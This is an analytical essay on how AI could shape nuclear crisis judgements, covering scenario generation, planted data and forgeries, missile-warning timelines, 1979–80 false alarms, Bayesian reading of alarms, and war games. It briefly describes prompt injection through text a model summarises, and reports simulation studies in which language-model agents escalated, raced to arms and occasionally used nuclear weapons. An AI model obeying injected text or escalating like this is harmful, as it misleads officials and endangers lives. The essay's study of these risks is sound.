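Suppose that after the explosion near the reef, staff officers ask a program for 50 ways the next week could go, and 20 of them end in nuclear war. That count depends on the wording of the request and the model's tendencies, so an official who took it to mean a risk of about 40% would be mistaken. If the officers had asked for 50 ways the crisis could end peacefully, none would have ended in nuclear war.

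The critics say such material could make a crisis worse in three ways. Officials who read about nuclear war every day may come to treat it as a normal possibility and plan around it. The program may also give an ambiguous act one clear, hostile explanation and leave out the others. And the scenarios can help cause the events they predict. If Washington puts bombers on alert because a scenario predicts a Chinese attack, and China disperses its missile launchers in response, the dispersal will seem to confirm the prediction.

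There is no good evidence yet that generated scenarios have this effect on officials in a real crisis, but the psychology behind the argument is much better established. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group gave 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. Adding a cause made the suspension seem more probable because it made a better story.

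People wrote those questions without AI, and planners have been producing alarming scenarios since the start of the Cold War. Generative AI lets them produce more scenarios, faster and with more polish. It is unclear whether this makes officials more gullible or causes them to lose interest.

The opposing case is that AI notices things people miss. Erskine and Miller, who worry about its influence on decisions for war, accept that machine learning can find correlations in large bodies of data that no person could uncover. They cite reports that contractors working with US special forces tried using it to predict attacks. In Afghanistan, an American tool called Raven Sentry looked for conditions that had preceded insurgent attacks. By late 2020 its warnings were right about 70% of the time, roughly the same rate as human analysts, and it produced them much faster. In a 2019 project on Chinese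 fentanyl trafficking, software found twice as many suspicious companies as people had found on their own, and many more suspicious individuals. The fentanyl result is harder to judge, because a longer list of suspects helps only if most of them are guilty.

AI could also widen the range of explanations that analysts consider. In 1984 American analysts gave too little weight to the possibility that Soviet leaders were really afraid. An AI program asked for ten explanations of the Soviet alert would almost certainly have included fear. The scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI might help leaders in a nuclear crisis see the situation as their opponents do, because it doesn't get angry or tired.

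The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because how far analysts can trust a pattern depends on how well they can test it. Insurgents in Afghanistan attacked often enough for the developers of Raven Sentry to learn how often it was wrong. Nuclear powers have had few serious crises and no nuclear war with each other, so nobody can check whether a program's "20% risk of nuclear use" is accurate. Analysts can reasonably use AI to suggest more explanations, since they can weigh each one themselves, but they have much less reason to accept its probabilities. It would also help to ask the AI for both harmless and hostile explanations, and to keep the stories it generates out of documents that report what has happened.

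### Planted data and forged media

CNN's sources described the ship report as an error, and nothing suggests that anyone planted it. But an opponent could try to cause such an error on purpose, and can now target the software that chooses what a person reads as well as the person.

The simplest way to deceive the software is to put false information where it will look, such as on websites or in public registers. Ships, for example, broadcast their own identity and position, and some operators have falsified these signals for years to evade sanctions. A language model may also treat text inside a document as an instruction, so a hostile author can try to influence the model's summary. Rival states know these public sources well. According to Schuler, Anthropic reported in September that a user linked to Iran had used its Claude models to build a system for tracking American naval forces from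 public information.

Combining public and secret material, as the chatbot did in the ship case, makes planted data more dangerous, because a false claim from a website can appear in the same paragraph as a genuine intercept and seem just as reliable. Repetition can also make a false claim seem reliable. If 30 websites copy one false article, a program may count them as 30 separate sources, and an analyst will have to trace the claim back to find that they all relied on the same article.

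Forged pictures, audio and video can put officials under pressure before anyone has examined the material. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly answered it with a real one. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes until local officials said there had been no explosion. After the explosion near the reef, a convincing fake video of the destroyer firing first could circulate in both countries before the ship's own recordings reached Washington.

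Software that detects forgeries helps, but forgers can test their work against it and try again. A digital signature added by the camera is stronger evidence because it can show that nobody has altered the file since, though not that the scene filmed was real. Most of the video in a crisis will come from phones and websites without such signatures.

Good forgeries also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. In 2023, the United States released its drone's video of the collision over the Black Sea, which showed the Russian fighter approaching and the drone's damaged propeller. If the Navy released the destroyer's video today, Beijing could claim it was AI-generated, and many people outside the United States might believe the claim.

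The best protection is to compare sources that an opponent would find hard to falsify together. Someone who forged a video of the destroyer firing would also have to make the ship's ammunition, other vessels' radar recordings and the damage to the boat's hull match it. Yet agreement between sources proves little if one side controls them all. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German intelligence had radio intercepts, reports of camps and equipment, and messages from its agents in Britain, all pointing to a large army that would land near Calais. The Allies had invented the army, staged the radio traffic, built dummy equipment and controlled the agents.

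## Judging signs of nuclear attack in the minutes available

Officials have only minutes to check a report of incoming missiles, whereas they can spend hours checking one about a ship's cargo. Suppose that three days after the explosion near the reef, Chinese missile launchers have already left their garrisons, and an American satellite detects heat that looks like several missiles rising from western China. The president's advisers would have to judge whether the United States was under attack before any radar could check the satellite's detection.

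### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline, which covers a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. Blair was the former launch officer who revealed Perimeter.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the engines |
| 4 | Warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
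| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and launch land-based missiles |
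| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

There are therefore about three minutes for the first assessment and about seven for the president, both longer than the 90 seconds two Chinese researchers have predicted. A Chinese intercontinental missile would also take roughly half an hour to arrive.

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might reach its target in only 12 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the last of the land-based missiles leaves its silo about ten minutes after the president gives the order. To launch them all in time, the president and his advisers would have to assess the warning and decide in about one minute. On October 3, 1979, the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, with a report of a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National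 Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The early steps may be less fixed than the table suggests. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle (*All the King's Weapons*, 2025) that officers normally bring in increasingly senior people before they call the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call him at once. They would also be more likely to notify him if the country was already in a crisis.

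### Launching before the warheads land

The president has to decide by about minute 17 only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. This option is called launch under attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington, points out that nobody could call the missiles back if the warning proved false.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, uses the phrase "employ before destruction" instead of "launch on warning" or "launch under attack" because people disagree about what those two terms mean. It reports that several administrations have kept the option of launching nuclear weapons before an attack destroys them, while planning not to rely on it.

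Missiles in silos create most of the time pressure because they can't move, while bombers can take off and submarines at sea are hard to find. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, told a House subcommittee that submarines provide 70% of the country's day-to-day nuclear capability, according to testimony in a National Institute for Public Policy collection. A president who waited could therefore lose every silo and still have most of the force.

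China could not destroy every U.S. missile silo today. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take 800, more than China's whole stockpile. Some Chinese warheads are also on missiles that cannot reach the United States. The president would therefore risk much less by waiting after a warning of Chinese missiles than after a warning of a massive Russian attack.

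Waiting is harder if the missiles may be heading for Washington. Chambers and colleagues note that a president who expected to die, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel pressure to order a strike immediately. Aircraft that can take over from ground command centres reduce that pressure.

Some experts want the United States to give up launch under attack. They argue, according to Congressional Research Service (2024), that a launch on a false warning would start a global nuclear war, and that a president without the option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option, because an attacker who can't count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. They also warn that a president might hesitate during a real attack and the rival might fire again.

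The president can wait, as the defenders say, but waiting may be harder than they think. At minute 10, an officer would be offering him a list of strikes and telling him that some would no longer be possible after another seven minutes.

### Two kinds of sensor

American crews look for agreement between infrared satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles, before they report an attack with high confidence. In their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this "dual phenomenology" a critical feature of the system.

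The rule works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. The radar behind Odom's early call had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, which had no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

Confirming a satellite warning by radar takes time, however. The main American warning radars have a range of about 3,000 miles, so they would detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. The president's first briefing might depend on satellites alone. Knight-Boyle points out that the president could order a launch before the radars provided any information, and the law does not require him to consult anyone.

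Matching readings from the sensors also show only that missiles are flying. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands during training, and one at first seemed to be heading towards the United States. During the reef crisis, China might fire DF-26 missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and satellites and radars could not show which type was on board.

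### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

False indications were routine. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers at the main command posts held 3,703 conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors, by Hart and Goldwater's count. They held another 147, about one every four days, to discuss detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms each led to a higher-level conference that brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever called the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

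The Senate report describes the alarms of June 1980. The best record of the November 1979 alarm is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

| Alarm | What screens showed | How long it lasted | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way | Less than six minutes | Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack |
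| June 3, 1980 | Two submarine missiles, more after 18 seconds, and later intercontinental missiles | Officers judged it false within minutes | No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern, and command posts had different figures |
| June 6, 1980 | Intercontinental missiles | Officers judged it false within minutes | Screens fed directly by the sensors showed no attack |

In November, a test scenario had entered the live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the result as a convincing picture of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled those bombers and missiles, noticed the problem within a minute because some sensors also sent them data directly. Comparing their screens with NORAD's would not have revealed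 the error, because the same computer supplied the picture to both.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Brown told Carter that commanders had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably right because it is more specific and dates from the month of the alarm, although he was trying to reassure the president.

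Brown also wrote that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5 a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on March 6 an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Officers recognised both errors at once because they were watching the tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, says that NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate building.

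A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the June alarms. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos, and NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending. They set off the second alarm when they ran the system in the same configuration again to find the fault.

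Bomber crews started their engines during both June alarms. On June 3, an airborne command post in the Pacific also took off. Engineers later changed the test message and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing warnings. In 1985 GAO told Congress that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities had cost more than $16 million. It also found that false reports had not stopped.

During one of these alarms, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. He first reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington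 and the faulty chip behind it, which turned zeros into twos, could easily have produced the figure 2,200.

### How close the alarms came to causing a launch

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO, however, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right if GAO meant bombers taking off, which is far short of an attack.

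The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that people would always catch a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. This criticism is persuasive because all three alarms came when no American or Soviet ships were fighting. The record is good evidence that trained crews can recognise a false alarm in calm periods, but much weaker evidence of what they would do in a war.

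An alarm can also frighten the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. A defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that crews could miss a real attack. In their report, they described an air of confusion after officers had decided that the June data was false, and asked whether crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. A crew that has seen 147 harmless detections could be slow to recognize a real attack in the next one.

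In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false because ground radars had not confirmed it and he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the error.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. This is probably an exaggeration, since he could not have ordered one and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But they would have been judging it as part of a frightened government. Yuri Andropov, who led the country by 1983, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive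 (2018).

Petrov's reasoning would be less safe today because American planners now think a rival might fire only one or a few nuclear weapons to force an end to a regional war. A warning of five missiles could fit such an attack.

### What one alarm is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States in a particular hour of the reef crisis is 1 in 10,000. The satellites would raise an alarm in 99% of attacks. They would also raise a false alarm in 0.1% of hours without an attack, or about nine times a year.

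By Bayes's rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The odds rise from 1/9,999 to about 0.099, a probability of 9%. Most alarms are false even though the sensor is very accurate, because hours with a real attack are rare.

If a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites', the odds rise by another factor of 990, which brings the probability to about 99%.

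Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same software, so that a false alarm from the satellites has a 50% chance of also appearing on the radar's screen. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% |
| Two alarms, when shared software repeats half of the false ones | 16% |

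The screens could look identical in the last two cases, so officers have to know how the data reached them to tell which probability applies. In November 1979, officers did this by checking the sensors directly.

The false-alarm rate could also rise in a war, when missiles, explosions and jamming would produce many more confusing signals. If it rose tenfold, a single alarm in this example would mean only about a 1% chance of attack. Using a rate measured in peacetime may therefore make a wartime alarm look much more convincing than it is.

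### How earlier judgements change the meaning of an alarm

The 1 in 10,000 in the example is the prior, the probability before the alarm. It comes from what analysts have already concluded about the rival's plans, fears and command system. Chambers and colleagues confirm that American officers would consider the international situation when judging whether a warning was false.

| Chance of attack in that hour, before the alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
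|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

The first row might describe a calm year. An attack would be very improbable even after two independent alarms, and officers would be right to look for a fault they had not thought of. In the last row, one alarm from one sensor would make an attack "very likely" in official language.

A mistake made days earlier can therefore change how an analyst interprets the same alarm. When the Chinese launchers left their garrisons, an analyst who considered that China might be hiding them out of fear put the chance that it was preparing an attack at 16%. An analyst who didn't consider that possibility put it at 56%. Suppose a government preparing an attack has a 1% chance of launching in any given hour, and no other government would launch. After one satellite alarm, the first analyst would put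 the chance of a real attack at 61% and the second at 85%.

Beliefs about automation affect the prior in the same way. Suppose that Xi is on the telephone with the president when the alarm sounds. An analyst who is sure that only Xi can order a launch may keep the prior at 1 in 10,000, which gives a 9% chance of attack after one alarm. Another analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has given launch authority to a system that could act without Xi, and a 1% chance that such a system, if it exists, would launch by mistake in that hour. This adds 1 in 1,000 to the prior and raises the chance of attack after one alarm to 52%.

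The second analyst may be wrong about China, but nobody could settle that in the warning crew's three minutes, so analysts have to examine the question before the crisis. They should also write down how they reached the prior, so that an officer who hears the alarm can see whether it depends on an intercept that someone has since withdrawn.

If officers already thought an attack more likely before the alarm because Chinese launchers had moved, they should not count the movement again as a reason to believe the alarm.

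### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

There is little public evidence so far that American missile warning uses AI. Correll testified that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because they help analyse large amounts of data. He also listed AI among the technologies the command wants to use as it modernises nuclear command and control. Neither remark shows that AI is now used to judge whether a missile warning is real.

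Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is giving priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It is also using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp's account is more specific and, for warning systems, probably closer to the truth. But AI could still influence a nuclear decision through intelligence reports, which affect how likely officials think an attack is before any warning arrives.

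*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could improve early warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a sensor.

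Fewer false alarms would help. If software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.01% and still detected 99% of attacks, the chance that an alarm signaled a real attack would rise from 9% to 50%. But engineers can measure the detection rate only on tests, exercises and ordinary launches, because nobody has attacked the United States with nuclear missiles. Software trained on those launches might dismiss an unfamiliar missile on an unusual path as a false alarm.

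In the three false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were working, and the errors arose in the computers and communications that handled their data. Software that looks for faulty sensors would therefore not have explained the alarms by itself. A program that compared the sensors' data with what the screens showed would have caught all three, but it would have needed only simple fixed rules. NORAD added such checks after June 1980 without machine learning.

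Combining warning data could also introduce a fault that affects more than one alarm. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that people miss. If this technology treated two alarms as independent when both had passed through the same faulty software, it could report a 99% chance of attack when the correct figure was 16%. An officer who saw only the final number could not detect the mistake.

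### Would AI give a president more time or better options?

AI could speed up the assessment of an attack, but it can't slow a missile or bring it within radar range sooner. In Blair's timeline, the first assessment takes about three minutes, so AI could save at most three minutes there. The president might then have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Preparing the briefing faster might save a little more.

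In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former State Department official, makes a stronger case for AI at the next step, when the president considers how to respond. He argues that the president now has a limited set of prepared strikes and little chance to change them in a few minutes. An AI program might let the president spare some targets, add others and see roughly how many civilians each plan would kill. Ford compares this with the advice a president can get now in those minutes, when there would be no time to consult a large group of experts.

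The Arms Control Association fears that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by an algorithm and overlook more creative solutions. Programs can produce wrong answers that sound confident, and automation bias may lead leaders to accept them. Ford recognises part of this danger, noting that overwhelmed operators could merely approve the machine's choices.

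Both sides could be right about the same program. It might produce a less destructive strike than any in the prepared book, and so save many lives if the attack were real. But it would not help the president decide whether there was an attack. If he spent one minute on each of four new options, he would have only three of his seven minutes left for that question. A good program would therefore need to include waiting as an option and show what the United States would still have if it waited.

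If AI saves time, commanders could give the extra minutes to the president, or they could start to expect a faster decision. The Pentagon's stated aim of a "decision advantage" could support either choice. Present evidence better supports using AI to find faults and clarify data than letting it produce a single probability of attack or a ranked list of strikes.

Much of the time pressure can be relieved in other ways. Chambers and colleagues recommend training the president's advisers, improving the links between the people on the call, and making forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. A president who is confident that he could still respond after the warheads land gains hours to decide, far more time than software could save.

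### Briefing the president

Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to distinguish how likely an event is from how strong the evidence is. The warning crews' scale of "no, medium or high" confidence doesn't make this distinction, so a president who hears "medium confidence" can't tell whether an attack has a 50% chance or looks probable on poor evidence. NORAD's practice during the March 1980 false alarms seems better. According to the records, it passed on two statements, apparently one about whether the system was working properly and one about whether the threat was real.

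A briefing could cover the essentials in about half a minute:

"Satellite data indicate five missiles rising from western China. We should be able to check this with radar within four minutes. A nuclear attack on the United States is very unlikely, about one chance in ten. We have low confidence in that estimate, because it depends on one kind of sensor and on AI software that sorted the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency disagrees and thinks an attack is likely, because Chinese missile submarines left port last night."

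The briefer should give the number because a president who heard only "very unlikely" might stop worrying. The briefer should also say how often similar alarms have been false, if anyone knows.

When the next evidence will arrive matters just as much. In the worked example, a radar alarm would raise the estimated chance of attack from 9% to 99%, while no alarm would lower it to about 0.1%. The president could then see how much he would learn by waiting four minutes, and the head of Strategic Command could tell him what he would lose.

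The briefing itself should include any dissenting estimate and the main reason for it. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The briefer should not average the estimates. If one group says 10% and another says 70%, a report of 40% would match neither estimate and would hide the disagreement about the submarines.

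It would also help if different people assessed the warning and presented the strike options. Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that the military keep these jobs separate, but in Blair's account the head of Strategic Command may brief the president on both and recommend a response. An officer who has just spent five minutes preparing a strike may find it harder to say that the warning is probably false.

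Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. In the half-minute briefing, the crew can mention the software that sorted the satellite data because they know about it. But if a chatbot had summarised the intercepts behind last week's estimate of Chinese intentions, the crew could mention that only if the analysts had recorded it at the time.

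## Testing assessments with war games and simulations

In a war game, people take the roles of officials or commanders, read about a crisis and decide what to do, while another team or a script supplies the rival's moves. Unlike a real crisis, the game can be repeated with a second group. If the two groups differ only in what they know about the rival's AI, their decisions may show how much that knowledge matters.

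In a war game, it is harder to test whether players misread a rival than how they act when they lack information. To detect misreading, the organisers need a rival with intentions of its own, usually a second team, and a record of what each side meant and how the other side interpreted it. If the rival follows a script, the game can show how players behave when they are unsure, but not how often they are wrong.

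War games have changed official thinking before. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the assumption that leaders could control nuclear escalation, though one game could not show how a real war would go.

### When players do not know the rival's AI

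The most direct public test was a pair of games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Green State and Purple State both had second-strike forces.

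The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups had the same goals and military balance, and differed only in the intelligence estimate they received of Purple State's AI. One group learned how capable the AI was, which was apparently about equal to Green State's. The other knew that Purple State had military AI, but not how good it was or how Purple State's leaders used it. The players did not know that Purple State would become more aggressive over the three rounds whatever they did.

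| Round | What Purple State did | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began a crisis with Orange State | None that was statistically significant, in the kinds of measures chosen or their overall force |
| 2 | Struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers | None that was significant, in targets or in perceived nuclear risk |
| 3 | Struck Green State's satellites, warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened nuclear use | None in perceived nuclear risk, but players who did not know the rival's AI chose significantly more forceful conventional attacks |

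The players' discussions suggest why the groups chose differently in the third round. Those who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes because they thought they were signalling to both the rival's leaders and its software, and wanted to leave both a way out. Those who did not know about it chose to hit harder to make up for what they could not see, which they called "escalating to de-escalate".

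The same pattern may have appeared in the first round, when each player picked three measures from a menu of 24, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The informed group chose the mildest grade ten times and the uninformed group four times. Grade 3 made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the informed group's. Informed players expected Purple State's AI to detect a faint signal, while the others probed to see what would happen. Taken alone, the gap at grade 3 would arise by chance about 3% of the time if every choice were independent. But each player made three choices, which may not have been independent of one another, and CSIS found no significant difference across all the grades.

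The groups also leaned towards different targets, though again the difference was not significant. Uninformed players mostly wanted to destroy weapons. Informed players were more interested in slowing the crisis down by confusing the systems that advised Purple State's leaders. Some uninformed players worried that an attack on communications would leave the rival's software working from old data and giving worse advice. Such an attack would be even more dangerous against a rival with a system like Perimeter.

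### Did ignorance matter only after fighting began?

CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two states are fighting below the nuclear threshold. The link between these gaps and escalation is plausible, and the players' own reasoning supports it, but it is much less certain that the effect occurs only once fighting has begun.

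The reported difference appeared after large attacks on Green State itself. "Once fighting has begun" is too broad a description of when ignorance mattered, because people had already died in round 2, including four from Green State.

The game was also too small to rule out earlier effects. If ignorance doubled the share of players choosing a forceful response, from 30% to 60%, an experiment with 14 or 15 people in each group would miss the difference more often than it detected it. The one positive result may be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. Players in the same room also talked to each other, so one persuasive officer could have swayed a whole group.

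The design does not test the possibility that worries intelligence analysts most, which is that an assessment might be wrong. The informed players had correct information because the organisers had invented the facts. An American president would have only an estimate, and a confident but wrong estimate could calm decision-makers as much as a correct one. Players also could not benefit from showing restraint, because the script had Purple State attack either way.

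CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and more variation in the rival's AI. So far, the games provide modest evidence that officials under attack will strike harder when they know little about a rival's AI, and hardly any evidence that knowing little is harmless before an attack.

### Earlier games about machines and escalation

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reported on a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

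The signal was flawed because an opponent has to take an announced software setting on trust, while the machines' faster reactions are real whether or not anyone believes the announcement. DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a summary of the study, says that deterrence used to depend largely on humans understanding other humans, but now also depends on people interpreting machines and on machines interpreting people and each other. A single game is evidence that such escalation can happen, but not of how often it would.

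Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran a more controlled comparison. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience formed seven American planning teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after an invented state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

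All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three strike recommendations would have come from exactly those three teams only one time in 35.

The drone teams looked for ways to calm the crisis without seeming weak. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and planned to send fighters with future drones. Two left the wreckage where it was. A team that chose a show of air power described it as a way "to do something but refuse to escalate". Players on the drone teams joked about the lost drone, while an army colonel on one of the other teams announced that the gloves were off.

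However, nobody played Katunia, so the game tested only the American side. It could not show whether a display of air power would have reassured Katunia's commanders or looked to them like preparation for an attack.

The crewed version also mixed the effect of having people aboard with the effect of people being killed. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued. Russia's behavior in 2015 fits this pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month.

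The reef case resembles the crewed version because sailors died. The restraint that follows the loss of a drone may not hold when a drone kills people, as Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's surveys of experts also suggest.

### An AI rival

More recent games have used AI to play the rival. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia, describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced a Russian side run by an off-the-shelf AI system in an imagined Arctic crisis. The institute wanted to test the AI rather than the attachés. It had given the system some extra prompting and a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation.

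The AI put realistic pressure on the attachés through economic coercion and ambiguous, deniable attacks. The National Security Institute found the AI much weaker at imitating leaders' psychology, strategic culture, friction between institutions, and the volatile, personal decisions typical of Russia in a crisis.

Those weaknesses matter for judging intent, because an analyst needs to understand friction between institutions to tell whether a strike was ordered or was a blunder. Players who practise against a smoothly coordinated AI opponent may come to expect real governments to be just as coordinated, one of the errors Jervis described in 1976.

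### Language models on both sides

Games cost much less to run when language models replace all the human players, so researchers can run hundreds where they once ran two. The best-known early attempt is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). It simulated eight nations, each run by a model that chose from 27 actions, over 14 days. The simulations started in one of three ways: in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models tested showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Their explanations sometimes included arguments for deterrence or a first strike.

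Those models are now very old, and the result also depended on the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) used two simple, non-technical changes to substantially reduce escalation in the same kind of simulation.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), one of the few studies to compare language models with people, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to the models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. According to Payne, the models also failed to respond meaningfully to differences in the opponent's character. That is a serious fault in a tool for studying how a particular rival would act.

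### Payne's nuclear crises

The largest contest of this kind to focus on nuclear war appeared in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against themselves, 329 turns in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

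Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 steps that ran from complete surrender, scored −95, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, scored 1,000. The models received each step's description but not its score. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally landing one to three steps higher, and only the side that took the action was told of the accident.

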